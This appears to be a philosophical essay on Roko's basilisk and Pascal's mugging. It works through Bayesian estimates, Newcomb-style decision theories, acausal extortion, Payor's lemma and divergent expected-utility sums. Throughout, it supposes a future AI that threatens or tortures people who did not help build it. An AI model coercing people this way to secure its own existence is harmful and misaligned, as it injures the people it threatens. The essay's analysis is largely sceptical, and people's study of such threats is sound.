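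Suppose that before the man spoke, your credence that he had superpowers was 10^−12. A being who can grant any wish has little use for 10 livres, so suppose it would try to get your wallet only one time in a million. An ordinary man waiting in a dark alley might try one time in a thousand. Then

(10^−6 × 10^−12) / (10^−6 × 10^−12 + 10^−3 × 1) ≈ 10^−15.

By asking for the wallet, the man has made it a thousand times less likely that he has superpowers.

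This result depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is easy to get wrong. Many men who approach strangers in alleys want their wallets, but hardly any claim to come from the Seventh Dimension. If an ordinary man would tell that story only once in a hundred million meetings, the same formula raises your credence to 10^−10. Hiller and Hasan say only that the comparison intuitively supports their conclusion. They are probably right, since swindlers often make extravagant promises, but nobody has measured how often either kind of speaker would say such a thing.

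Your choice also depends on what the man would do to you if he were a powerful being. A reader of the LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* pointed out that a mugger's offer draws attention to the hypothesis that he will keep his word, but must also make other strange hypotheses more likely, such as that he is an evil tempter. The reader saw no reason to think the offer favours any one of these hypotheses enough to matter.

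With large stakes, though, a small difference can matter. Suppose an honest being who harms people for refusing and a tempter who harms people for complying each start with a probability of 10^−12. The honest being would make this demand twice in a million meetings, the tempter once in a million, and an ordinary man once in a thousand. After you hear the demand, *pT* is 2 × 10^−15 and *pC* is 10^−15. The threat is now twice as likely as the counter-threat, but both probabilities have fallen so far that, if the harm is 10^15 units, complying is still 99 units worse than refusing. If the harm were 10^18 units, complying would be 900 units better.

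So the footnote gives you a good reason to doubt the mugger, but it doesn't show that his demand leaves the two sides balanced.

### When the agent has said nothing

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, the mugger suggests to the reader that anyone could imagine he is the next person they will meet and hand over their wallet in return for an offer he hasn't made. The stranger replies that someone who really was about to receive all that happiness probably wouldn't learn of it from an imaginary mugger in a philosophy journal.

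Under Bayes' rule, talk about an agent is evidence for it only if people would be more likely to talk that way if the agent were real. An AI that doesn't exist yet can't have prompted Roko to write his post. People invent frightening stories about machines anyway, so you should expect about as much discussion of the basilisk whether or not anything like it ever exists. Reading a hundred posts about it should barely change *pT*.

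The agent's silence doesn't count against the hypothesis, because an agent that can't communicate with you would be silent anyway. Some people find it sinister that this makes the hypothesis hard to refute, but it also means they can't have found any evidence for it.

Discussion could also matter by inspiring somebody to build such an agent. If *pT* and *pC* both started at 10^−12, discussion would have to raise *pT* by more than 10% to change the decision, without also encouraging anyone to build an AI that opposes threats.

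### “But there must be some chance”

A frightened person may accept all this but reply that there must still be some small chance, and that a small chance is enough when the stakes are so high. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises a similar move by longtermists, who think we should give great weight to the effects of our actions on the far future. Some of them rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of a catastrophe ending humanity's prospects is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

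Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it. He complains that its defenders instead give it a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, and rely on the enormous number of possible future people for the rest of their argument.

He answers with what he calls the naming game. God might punish believers who aren't named Carol, or a dictator named Carol might torture every living being for a very long time. Anyone can keep naming possibilities like these. He thinks the right reply is to explain why the story is implausible, rather than to name a kindly dictator called Darryl.

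He also argues that very low probabilities are normal. At most a hundred mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a probability of 1%, and people can tell countless stories about the far future. Thorstad would give a probability of less than 10^−100 to a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. At a probability of 10^−100, a harm of 10^15 units has an expected value of 10^−85 units.

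Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the people he criticises, replied in the comments that his 1% was only an illustration. His point was that a hypothesis may be likely enough to matter in an expected value calculation even if the arguments for it are inconclusive, so a critic has to show that its probability is negligible. He had also made an exception for cases in which an opposite possibility cancels the first, and he doesn't find the carols remotely as credible as the time of perils.

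Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic, but that doesn't help the frightened person much. Yetter-Chappell was defending a hypothesis that he considers credible for other reasons, and believing in the basilisk would require separate reasons. Thorstad's counting argument shows only that most detailed stories must be very improbable. *pT* is the total probability of every story in which some agent punishes refusal, and it can be much larger than the probability of any single story.

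Thorstad's warning about repeating the move is more useful here. Suppose someone raises four separate doubts about a threat, and you answer each by saying that there is still a 1% chance. Together those answers multiply the threat's probability by 10^−8, so an expected harm of 1,000 units falls to a hundred-thousandth of a unit. (The doubts do have to be separate. If they are four ways of putting one objection, you should count it once.)

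### Why punish anyone afterwards?

For the basilisk, the most important of these doubts is whether the AI would carry out its threat. Yudkowsky calls this the most blatant obstacle in a 2014 statement reproduced in the LessWrong post *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. By the time the AI can punish you, you have already either helped or not, so punishing you would use up resources and gain it nothing.

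A kidnapper has a selfish reason to carry out his threat, because if he lets a hostage go unharmed after the family refuses to pay, the next family may refuse as well. A future AI might also want a reputation for ruthlessness among the agents it will meet later, but that reputation can't influence people who made their choices before the AI existed.

Yudkowsky's argument relies on causal decision theory, the view that you should choose the act with the best effects. On this view, the AI has no reason to punish anyone for what they did in the past, because nothing it does can change that. Causal decision theory is the standard academic view, but Yudkowsky is one of its critics.

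### Newcomb's problem

The best-known challenge to causal decision theory is Newcomb's problem. You have two boxes in front of you, a transparent one that contains $1,000 and an opaque one that contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor studied how you make decisions. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

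Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes. The predictor has already filled one box or left it empty, and either way you get an extra $1,000 by taking the other one too. But if she is usually right, people who take both usually get $1,000, and people who take only the box she may have filled usually get $1 million.

The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability *q*, people who take one box receive $1,000,000 × *q* on average, and people who take both receive $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*) + $1,000. The first amount is larger when *q* is above 50.05%. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls it a common misconception that problems of this kind arise only with a perfect predictor.

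Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* proposes a theory that recommends taking one box. The LessWrong Wiki's *Timeless decision theory* sums it up as deciding as if you were determining the output of the abstract computation you implement. Two calculators of the same design will both show 56 if you enter 7 × 8 into each, although neither affects the other. Similarly, if the predictor works out your choice by going through your reasoning, her answer and yours come from the same calculation, so under Yudkowsky's theory you should choose as if you were determining both.

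Philosophers have not generally accepted this. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed a related theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal that rejected it, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks their account is wrong. But someone who wants to dismiss the basilisk shouldn't rely on Schwarz being right, because a future AI might disagree with him.

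### The hitchhiker and the driver

Another puzzle about prediction is closer to the basilisk. A man without cash is stranded in the desert. A selfish driver will take him to town only if he predicts that the man will pay him when they arrive. Once they are in town, the driver can't make him pay.

A man who follows causal decision theory wouldn't pay after getting a ride, because he would already have what he wanted. The driver foresees this and leaves him behind. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) counts this outcome as a loss of $1 million, so a 70% chance of it has an expected value of −$700,000. A man who follows timeless decision theory would pay, and the driver foresees this too and gives him a ride.

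In Roko's story, the AI is the hitchhiker and you are the driver. Helping the AI before it exists corresponds to giving the ride, and the AI's effort in punishing everyone who refused corresponds to paying the fare. The hitchhiker has a reason to pay only because the driver is good at telling who will. If the driver had to guess, honest hitchhikers would get no more rides than liars, and they would still pay for the rides they got.

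The same condition can be written as a formula. Let *G* be what the agent gains from each person who complies, and let *c* be the cost of punishing each person who refuses. Let *a* be the share of people who would comply if the agent really does follow through, and *b* the share who would comply if it doesn't. Follow-through pays only if

(*a* − *b*) × *G* > (1 − *a*) × *c*.

Suppose *G* is 1,000 and *c* is 10. If *a* is 2% and *b* is 1%, the agent gains 10 per person by following through and spends 9.8, for a net gain of 0.2. If *a* is only 1.5%, it gains 5 and spends 9.85, for a net loss of 4.85. If people can't tell the two kinds of agent apart, *a* equals *b*, and the agent spends its resources without gaining anything.

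An acausal threat therefore needs people whose predictions depend on what the agent will really do, and who act on those predictions. The agent must also know it is dealing with such people and follow a decision theory that treats this as a reason to carry out the threat.

The future agent might not follow a decision theory like Yudkowsky's. Some people argue that any intelligent agent would switch to such a theory, because an agent that keeps its commitments does better. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni replies that keeping a commitment benefits an agent when making it causally influences other people's predictions, and that this doesn't justify accepting the same losses when it has no such influence. Someone who sees you sign a contract can take it into account, but an AI created after your choice can't show you a commitment before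 you choose.

### Bluffing is cheaper

Even an AI that accepted timeless decision theory would prefer that you believed its threat without it having to carry the threat out. Yudkowsky compares this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Under his theory, two players who know enough about each other can cooperate even if they play only once. But each would most like to betray the other while the other cooperates, wrongly believing that the cooperation is mutual.

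In the basilisk case, the AI would betray you by letting you believe in the threat and then punishing nobody. To rule that out, you would need to know the AI well enough to tell whether it would punish you or is only bluffing. Yudkowsky doubts that a human could do this, and asks why anyone would try, since success would only give the AI a reason to carry out the punishment.

*Worrying less about acausal extortion* adds that if such threats could work on humans, thinking about them would probably make matters worse. If they can't, the worry is mostly a waste of time.

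I find this the most convincing reply to the basilisk because it doesn't depend on settling the dispute about decision theory. An AI that follows causal decision theory has no reason to punish you for the past, and one that follows timeless decision theory has a reason only if you can detect a bluff, which you almost certainly can't. Yudkowsky says he knows of other obstacles but has chosen not to describe them, so nobody else can judge them.

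The argument relies on how little humans know, so it may not apply to extortion between two AIs. One commenter on the post agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what will happen once AIs exist.

### Refusing as a policy

You can also remove an agent's reason to threaten you by being someone who ignores threats. *Functional Decision Theory* describes a blackmailer who predicts perfectly and blackmails only people she foresees will pay, so she never threatens someone who would refuse. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* recommends deciding in advance to ignore all blackmail and to accept only trades that benefit both sides. A reader also argues in the comments that if you pay the mugger, anyone can take your money with the same story.

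This changes the calculation because *pT* now depends on whether you are someone who refuses threats. Suppose the agent threatens only people it expects to give in, and mistakes one refuser in a hundred for such a person. If you are a refuser, *pT* falls from 10^−12 to 10^−14. The expected harm of refusing is then 10 units, less than the 100 you would lose by complying.

A policy of refusing the basilisk's threat can still work for people who adopt it after weeks of worry, though some of them fear it is too late. An accurate predictor would foresee what they finally do, including a late refusal, so they don't need to have vowed to refuse before they first heard the idea.

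The policy does nothing against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward instead of making a threat, as the LessWrong post acknowledges. It also works only on agents that care how you respond. An agent might punish people out of spite, or for having a policy of refusing. *Functional Decision Theory* accepts that no decision theory is safe from someone who punishes you for the way you make decisions.

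An agent might also apply the same policy to everyone. Suppose that 30% of people would comply if it followed through and nobody would if it didn't, with *G* at 1,000 and *c* at 100. By the formula, it gains 300 per person and loses 70, so it follows through even though most people refuse. Your refusal wouldn't protect you, because the agent punishes refusers to influence other people.

Even a clever agent might make a threat that somebody refuses. DiGiovanni distinguishes a strategy that turns out best from one that is best given what the agent knows when it chooses. An agent can reasonably bet that people will give in, turn out to be wrong, and then carry out a punishment that leaves everyone worse off.

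### Conflicting demands and shared norms

If many future agents would like to influence you, each has less to gain by punishing you. For example, one possible AI might want you to help build it, while another wants you to help build something else. You can't tell which to obey, so neither gets much more help by carrying out its threat, and *a* − *b* shrinks for both. Rival agents therefore make punishment less likely, as well as adding counter-threats.

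Agents that make acausal threats might agree on a single demand if their goals were compatible. Some people argue that agents clever enough to make these threats would also be clever enough to agree, but two agents that each want to prevent the other from existing have no demand to share. Even a group that did agree would gain nothing from it unless you could work out what the agreement was.

In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch expects agents to agree on something more reassuring. He imagines civilisations that can't communicate but can reason about one another. In many stories about this, each civilisation simulates the other, which leads to simulations inside simulations. Critch thinks it would take much less computation for them to write out arguments about what both would accept, and he uses Payor's lemma to show that such arguments don't have to go on forever.

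Let *x* be the claim that everyone keeps a certain norm, and let □ mean "it is provable that". Suppose the agents can prove that □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. In words, they will all keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of their keeping it would be enough to make it true. The lemma then takes six steps:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), because if *x* is true, it is true whether or not anyone can prove it.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because a proof of *x*, together with step 1, gives a proof of □*x* → *x*.
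3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because steps 1 to 4 are a proof of step 4.
6. *x*, from steps 3 and 5.

So they all keep the norm without having to simulate anyone. The lemma applies to any norm that meets the condition, so it doesn't show which norms agents would choose. Critch suggests that they would favour respect for boundaries, such as getting someone's consent before entering their home or interfering with their part of the universe. An agent that tortured people to influence their choices would break such a norm.

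This gives you some reason to lower *pT*, but it is hard to say how much. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover such norms and obey them. The norms might also protect only those able to bargain, just as most people disapprove of cruelty to one another but still eat animals from factory farms. A commenter on the essay asks who would count as a partner in the agreement, and mentions that studies of acausal cooperation on Earth have found mixed evidence that it works. An agent who punished you for complying would also be breaking the same norm, so *pC* should fall as well.

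### Would a future agent want to have existed?

People who still fear the basilisk often argue that its wishes are predictable. An AI can usually do more for its goal, whatever that is, if it exists, so nearly all future AIs would prefer that people had helped to create them. If so, more agents would want to punish people for refusing to help than for helping, and the opposing threats wouldn't cancel out.

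The premise is plausible, and it is a better reason for expecting an imbalance than the fame of Roko's post. But an AI that wants to exist doesn't necessarily want other AIs to exist. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips could lose everything to a rival that came first, so it would prefer that you hadn't helped the rival. To act on the argument, you would have to know which AIs each of your actions made more likely.

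The argument also doesn't explain why the AI would carry out its threat. By the time an AI can punish anyone, it already exists, and punishing people can't make it exist any earlier. Defenders of the argument reply that on a timeless view, an AI with a policy of punishing people would exist in more possible worlds, because people in those worlds would foresee the policy and help. This reply is coherent, but it assumes that people can tell which AIs have the policy. An AI's preference for existing makes *G* large but doesn't make *a* greater than *b*.

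### Prediction without much detail

Perhaps you could follow the short piece of reasoning that leads a superintelligent AI to punish people without understanding most of its mind. Similarly, you can't predict a chess program's next move, but you can be fairly sure that it would sooner give up a pawn than its queen.

Nate Soares makes a similar point in *Notes on can you control the past*, where he shows that a simple choice can be predictable even if the person making it is otherwise unpredictable. He imagines Omicron, the little sister of a powerful predictor called Omega. Omicron can't work out what you would draw on a whiteboard, but she can easily tell whether you would take one box or two.

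This is a good reason to think that a future AI could predict you, but a much weaker reason to think that you could predict the AI. The chess program isn't trying to mislead you about how much it values its queen. But an AI that wanted your help would want you to expect punishment whether or not it meant to punish anyone, so the short piece of reasoning would look the same to you either way.

The objection still has some force, because even a weak connection can make follow-through worthwhile if the agent has a great deal to gain. If *G* is a billion times *c*, the agent should expect a net gain from following through as soon as *a* exceeds *b* by about one part in a billion. Nobody can show that the difference is smaller than that, or that it is positive at all. People who foresaw that an AI would torture them for refusing might work harder to prevent anyone from building it, and *a* would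 then be less than *b*. So the chance of follow-through is probably small, though I see no way to show that it is zero.

### Back to the worked example

Suppose the argument about existing succeeds and the threat is more likely than the counter-threat, as in the earlier example with a difference of three bits. In that example, complying avoided 875 more units of expected harm than it caused, before subtracting the 100 units given up by complying.

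Those probabilities came from the lengths of the two descriptions, which simply included the punishment as part of the story. Now take them to cover everything up to the moment of punishment, and let *f* be the chance that the agent then follows through. If *f* is the same for both agents, the advantage of complying is

875 × *f* − 100.

| Chance of follow-through | *pT* | *pC* | Advantage of complying, in units |
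|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^−12 | 1.25 × 10^−13 | 775 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^−13 | 6.25 × 10^−14 | 338 |
| 20% | 2 × 10^−13 | 2.5 × 10^−14 | 75 |
| 11.4% | 1.14 × 10^−13 | 1.43 × 10^−14 | about 0 |
| 5% | 5 × 10^−14 | 6.25 × 10^−15 | −56 |
| 1% | 10^−14 | 1.25 × 10^−15 | −91 |

The threat is eight times as likely as the counter-threat in every row, but refusing is still better once the chance of follow-through drops below about 11%. Below that point, the difference between the two expected harms is less than 100 units.

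The arguments about bluffing and the past apply to both agents, so it is reasonable to start by assuming they are equally likely to follow through, but they might not be. If the agent who punishes refusal had a 5% chance of following through and the one who punishes compliance had a 40% chance, the expected harms would cancel and complying would be 100 units worse than refusing. If the first had a 20% chance and the second never followed through, complying would be 100 units better.

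The 11% figure also depends on the size of the harm. At 10^18 units, complying is better unless the chance of follow-through is below about one in 8,750. Larger punishments may take more resources to carry out, which would make bluffing more attractive as the threat grew, but an agent with plenty of resources might hardly notice the difference.

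## Check that the expected value exists when stakes are unlimited

So far each threat has had a fixed size, usually 10^15 units, but nothing about an unknown agent fixes the size. If one agent might do you 10^15 units of harm, another might do twice as much, and so on without limit. To compare complying with refusing, you must add up the expected harm from every threat, do the same for every counter-threat, and subtract one total from the other. This works if both totals are finite, but if both are infinite the difference is undefined.

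### Totals that never settle

The standard example is the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays you $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the first heads comes on toss *n* is 1/2^*n* and the prize is 2^*n* dollars, so each possible result adds $1 to the expected value. There are infinitely many possible results, so the expected value is infinite. Yet half of all players win only $2, and Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, think most people wouldn't pay more than $25 to play.

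Infinite totals can't rank the options, as with Duncan's two lottery tickets. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that a one-half chance of playing this game has the same infinite expected value as playing it for certain.

Threats produce the same kind of sum if the harm grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks. Under a complexity prior, a claim needs a description of about 332 bits to have a probability as low as 10^−100, and the full description of a claim about 10^100 victims might well be that long. But changing 10^100 to 10^(10^100) takes only a few more symbols, while a probability low enough to offset the larger number would require a description of more than 10^100 bits. Yudkowsky later complained that the 10^18 happy days in Bostrom's version of the mugging were too few to show the problem, because an ordinary complexity penalty can offset a number that size.

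### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the problem is general. He imagined an agent that gives numbers to an unknown environment and gets numbers back. The agent has tried some inputs and is now considering a new one, *k*. He made three assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far. (A function is computable if a program can work out each of its values and then stop.)
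- Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability, and some computable rule gives a positive lower limit for it.
- The utility of an output can be as large as you like, in either direction, and is always at least as large in size as some computable function that has no limit either.

The expected utility of trying *k* is therefore undefined. A complexity prior meets the second assumption, because any program for a hypothesis puts a lower limit on the hypothesis's probability.

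The proof uses a function that grows extraordinarily fast. List all programs in a fixed order, and let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints when you give it *k*. However fast a computable function grows, *B* exceeds it infinitely often. To see why, suppose that some computable function *F* were always greater than *B*. A standard theorem lets you write a program that prints *F*(*p*), where *p* is the program's own place in the list. But *B*(*p*) is at least as large as anything the first *p* programs print, so it is at least *F*(*p*), which contradicts the supposition. (If *B* exceeded a computable function only finitely often, adding a constant to that function would produce an *F* of this kind.)

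De Blanc then built a series of hypotheses that agree with everything the agent has seen, but predict that *k* will produce an output with a utility of at least *B*(*n*) in size. Their probabilities have a computable lower limit, so they can't shrink fast enough to offset the growth of *B*. For infinitely many of these hypotheses, probability times utility is at least 1 in size. The sum that defines expected utility therefore never settles on a value, because its terms don't shrink towards zero. De Blanc concluded that a computable utility function guarantees a definite expected utility only if it is bounded, meaning that there is a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be.

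De Blanc's second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), covers an agent that acts repeatedly and cares about everything it will perceive. If there is no limit to how good its experiences can be, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If there is also no limit to how bad they can be, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. An agent in that position can't use expected utility to choose between any two policies, even if no one has threatened it.

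De Blanc admitted that it is questionable to assume an agent cares only about its own perceptions, which is like assuming that a person cares about seeing her family and friends but not about the people themselves. The second theorem doesn't directly apply to Yudkowsky's mugging, because the victims are strangers you would never see, though de Blanc thought the argument might extend further. The theorem applies more naturally to the basilisk, because the person who refuses would experience the punishment.

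### The Pasadena game

When gains and losses are both unlimited, the total can look finite and still be meaningless. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek showed this in *Vexing expectations* (2004) with what they called the Pasadena game. As before, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the payoff is

(−1)^(*n*−1) × 2^*n* / *n*,

so you win if *n* is odd and pay if *n* is even.

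| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

If you add the last column from the top, you get 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …, which settles on the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Now add the same numbers in a different order, with two losses after each gain:

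1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Combining each gain with the loss just after it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …. Every term is half the corresponding term in the first sum, so the total is half of ln 2, or about 0.35, even though you have used every number exactly once. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011) point out in *Value without Absolute Convergence* that if you instead take two gains before each loss, the total is 1.5 × ln 2, or about 1.04.

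You can reach any other total in the same way, because the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach 100, you add gains until the total passes 100, then losses until it drops below 100, and repeat. The terms keep shrinking, so you overshoot by less and less. This wouldn't work with 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + …, which comes to 2/3 in any order. Its terms add up to only 2 if you ignore the minus signs, so the gains and the losses each have a finite total.

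Nover and Hájek imagine writing each of a game's payoffs on a card, dropping the cards, and picking them up in a different order. It is obviously still the same game, so its expected value can't depend on the order of the cards. But the sum that would give the expected value does change with the order, so the game has no expected value.

Some philosophers have tried to assign an expected value anyway. Lauwers and Vallentyne argue that certain orders are special, such as the natural order of the days in a life, since nobody can live through Monday and Wednesday without living through Tuesday. But they accept that a collection of people has no such order, and possible future agents are surely more like people than like days. You could list the agents from simplest to most complex, or from least to most harmful, but it is hard to see why either order should determine how dangerous it is to refuse.

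Kenny Easwaran proposed that the game is worth ln 2 because, if you fix a large enough number of plays in advance, your average winnings will almost certainly be close to that. Sprenger and Heesen object that this ignores some very improbable results, and that the game's value depends on which ones you ignore. Leaving out only the worst losses makes the game infinitely good, and leaving out only the best wins makes it infinitely bad.

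### Opposing threats without a limit

The worked example extends in the same way. Suppose the first threat has a probability of 10^−12 and a harm of 10^15 units. Each later threat is half as likely as the one before and twice as harmful, so every threat adds 1,000 units of expected harm. Suppose too that each threat has a matching counter-threat with the same probability and harm, and that at most one of all these agents is real.

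If you pair each threat with its matching counter-threat, every pair cancels, and complying is worse by the usual 100 units. But you could also group the first two threats with the first counter-threat, the next two with the second, and so on. This still uses each hypothesis once, but every group leaves 1,000 units in favour of complying, so the advantage of complying grows without limit. Grouping two counter-threats with each threat gives the opposite result.

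This is a problem for Hiller and Hasan's pairing argument. Their stranger says that Pascal can discount an endless series of possible rewards from the mugger if he can match it one to one with an equally good series on the other side. Such a matching would make the total zero for a finite list, but not for an endless list whose terms don't shrink, because grouping the same possibilities differently gives different totals.

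Another argument for refusing doesn't depend on a total expected value. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better chance. In the mirror-image example, complying and refusing carry the same chance of each enormous harm, but complying also loses you 100 units, so refusing dominates.

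However, this argument fails if even one counter-threat is slightly less likely than its mirror image. Complying then gives you a slightly better chance of avoiding harms of at least that size, and neither act dominates. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which defends stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice, compares the Pasadena game with a guaranteed 100 units. Neither dominates, so the theory permits you to choose either. It would also permit either complying or refusing once the symmetry was broken.

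Mark Colyvan suggested comparing two options by subtracting their values in each possible state of the world before adding anything up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* illustrates this with a game that always pays $1 more than the St. Petersburg game. Both games have infinite expected value, but the difference is $1 in every state, so the higher-paying game is better by $1. The method doesn't help with threats and counter-threats, though, because the differences form a series with no well-defined sum.

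The same problem affects ordinary choices. Hájek and Michael Smithson imagine someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If she gives even a tiny credence to ending up in a Pasadena game, the expected value of each dinner is undefined. So if you could ignore the basilisk because its expected value doesn't exist, by the same argument she would have no reason to prefer either dinner.

### Pascal's four answers

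Hiller and Hasan's Pascal runs into this problem by trying to be careful. He has learned not to name a single probability before he hears the promise, so he offers a formula instead. If the mugger promises *x* days of bliss, the chance that he will deliver them is

1 / (10^6 × (*x* + 1,000)).

The chance of receiving even one day is about one in a billion, and it falls as the promise grows. The expected reward stays below a millionth of a day, however many days the mugger promises.

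To value the offer before hearing it, Pascal also needs the chance that the mugger will promise each number of days. He guesses 1/2^*n* for *n* days. The expected reward is then the sum, over every *n* from 1 upwards, of

*n* / (2^*n* × 10^6 × (*n* + 1,000)).

Hiller and Hasan give the total as about 1 × 10^−9 days, but it is closer to 2 × 10^−9, because the sum of *n*/2^*n* is exactly 2 and the rest of the denominator is close to 10^9 for the values of *n* that contribute most to the sum. Either total is far too small to justify handing over a wallet.

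The mugger then introduces his Boss. For any offer of *n* days, he says, 2^*n* other people like him are silently promising Pascal the same number of days. The expected number of days therefore goes up by a factor of 2^*n*, which cancels the 2^*n* in the denominator and leaves

*n* / (10^6 × (*n* + 1,000)).

As *n* grows, this term approaches one millionth instead of shrinking to zero. The total passes one day after slightly more than a million terms and grows without limit. Pascal protests that the chance of the mugger being serious about these other people is only one in 1,000 quadrillion (10^18). But if every term is divided by 10^18, the sum still reaches the same total after about 10^18 times as many terms.

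He tries a third formula, with 2^*x* in place of *x*, so that the probability falls exponentially. The sum converges again, but the mugger asks why he didn't choose this formula in the first place. Pascal can say only that it gives the answer he wants. He decides that he has four options, all of them bad:

1. He can set a lowest probability for any promise, however large. The mugger will then name a reward big enough to make paying worthwhile.
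2. He can let the probability fall only as fast as the rewards grow. The Boss can then make the sum diverge, as in the St. Petersburg game.
3. He can make the probability fall much faster, and change the formula whenever the mugger describes greater powers. This keeps the wallet safe, but he has no independent reason for it.
4. He can refuse to give any probability. Then he has to explain why he is willing to give probabilities for anything else.

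The third option is less bad than the mugger suggests. Pascal didn't know about the Boss when he gave his first formula, and a person may revise an estimate after learning something new. But he has no reason for the probability to fall quickly enough every time. Hiller and Hasan think he doesn't need one, because the many-muggers reply cancels the whole series, but this argument runs into the problem with endless pairings. Other writers have tried to fix the sum itself by limiting either how much an outcome can matter or how likely the largest outcomes can be.

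### A limit on utility

De Blanc thought that a bounded utility function might be the simplest repair. The harm an agent threatens can keep growing, but its importance to you approaches a ceiling. Suppose, for example, that a harm of *h* units counts as

*h* × *M* / (*h* + *M*),

where the ceiling *M* is 10^15. Small harms count almost in full and enormous ones count as nearly 10^15. If *pT* is 10^−12, there are no counter-threats, and complying costs 100 units, the results are:

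| Threatened harm | What it counts as | Advantage of complying, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | about 10^12 | −99 |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^14 | 400 |
| 10^18 | 9.99 × 10^14 | 899 |
| 3^^^^3 | almost 10^15 | about 900 |

The mugger gains almost nothing by raising the threat from 10^18 to 3^^^^3. All the sums also converge now, because the probabilities add up to at most 1 and no harm counts for more than 10^15. The order of adding therefore makes no difference, and opposite threats can cancel as before. But complying is still 400 units better in the original example. To justify refusing every threat with a probability of 10^−12, you would need a ceiling of 10^14 or less. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* gives a similar example with a ceiling of 20 billion, where an agent would still hand over $20 if it thought the mugger had a better than one-in-a-billion chance of delivering that much.

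Sprenger and Heesen think that a limit is realistic. Without one, a person should be willing to trade a long and happy life for a gamble in which she has one chance in 10^100 of getting something even better and otherwise loses everything she values. They add that hardly anyone would notice the difference between having 10^50 dollars and 10^100 dollars.

The usual axioms of decision theory also provide an argument that utility has a limit. The continuity axiom holds that if you prefer C to B and B to A, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be $1, B be $2, and C be a prize of infinite value. A gamble with any chance of C, however small, is better than $2, and a gamble with no chance of C is just $1, so no gamble is as good as $2. The axiom therefore rules out anything of infinite value, including the St. Petersburg game, and if utility had no limit, someone could always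 construct such a game. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who thinks the game is infinitely valuable has a reason to reject the axiom.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal agent might one day reach its utility limit, find every further action worthless, and sit still until it starved. This is a good objection to a fixed cut-off, but it doesn't work against a ceiling that utility approaches without ever reaching, because the agent can always gain more, though the gain may be extremely small.

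The moral objection is harder to answer. Under the formula in the example, going from 10^18 units of harm to 10^19 adds less than 0.1% to what the harm counts as. If each unit is a stranger's suffering, ten times as many victims make almost no difference. The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* says it is plausible that a person's own welfare is limited, but finds no convincing argument that the badness of moral catastrophes is. One reader replied that people refuse to pay the mugger because they don't let tiny chances sway them, which is how someone with bounded utility behaves. That may describe most people accurately, but it doesn't show that they are right to refuse.

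A limit is therefore easier to defend against the basilisk, which threatens you, than against Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens strangers.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the probabilities instead. In a 2007 reply to Yudkowsky, quoted in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, he proposed that when a great many people could be hurt, what happens to them probably has little to do with what any random person claims to be able to do. Few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. If 20 quadrillion lives depend on one person's choice, only about one person in 20 quadrillion can be the one who chooses, so before you look at any evidence, the probability that you are that person is equally small.

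The leverage penalty, as Yudkowsky called it, assigns a starting probability of about 1/*N* to a claim that you can affect *N* people. The expected number of people affected therefore stays at about one, and the mugger can't improve his offer by naming a larger number.

The penalty isn't enough to make the sum converge. If there is a 1/*N* chance that you can save *N* people, a 1/(*N* + 1) chance that you can save *N* + 1, and so on forever, each possibility adds one expected life and the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore added a complexity penalty. With both penalties, a hypothesis that takes *K* bits to state has a probability of about 2^−*K*/*N*. Multiplying by *N* leaves 2^−*K*, and these numbers add up to at most 1. The totals on both sides are finite, so you can subtract one from the other.

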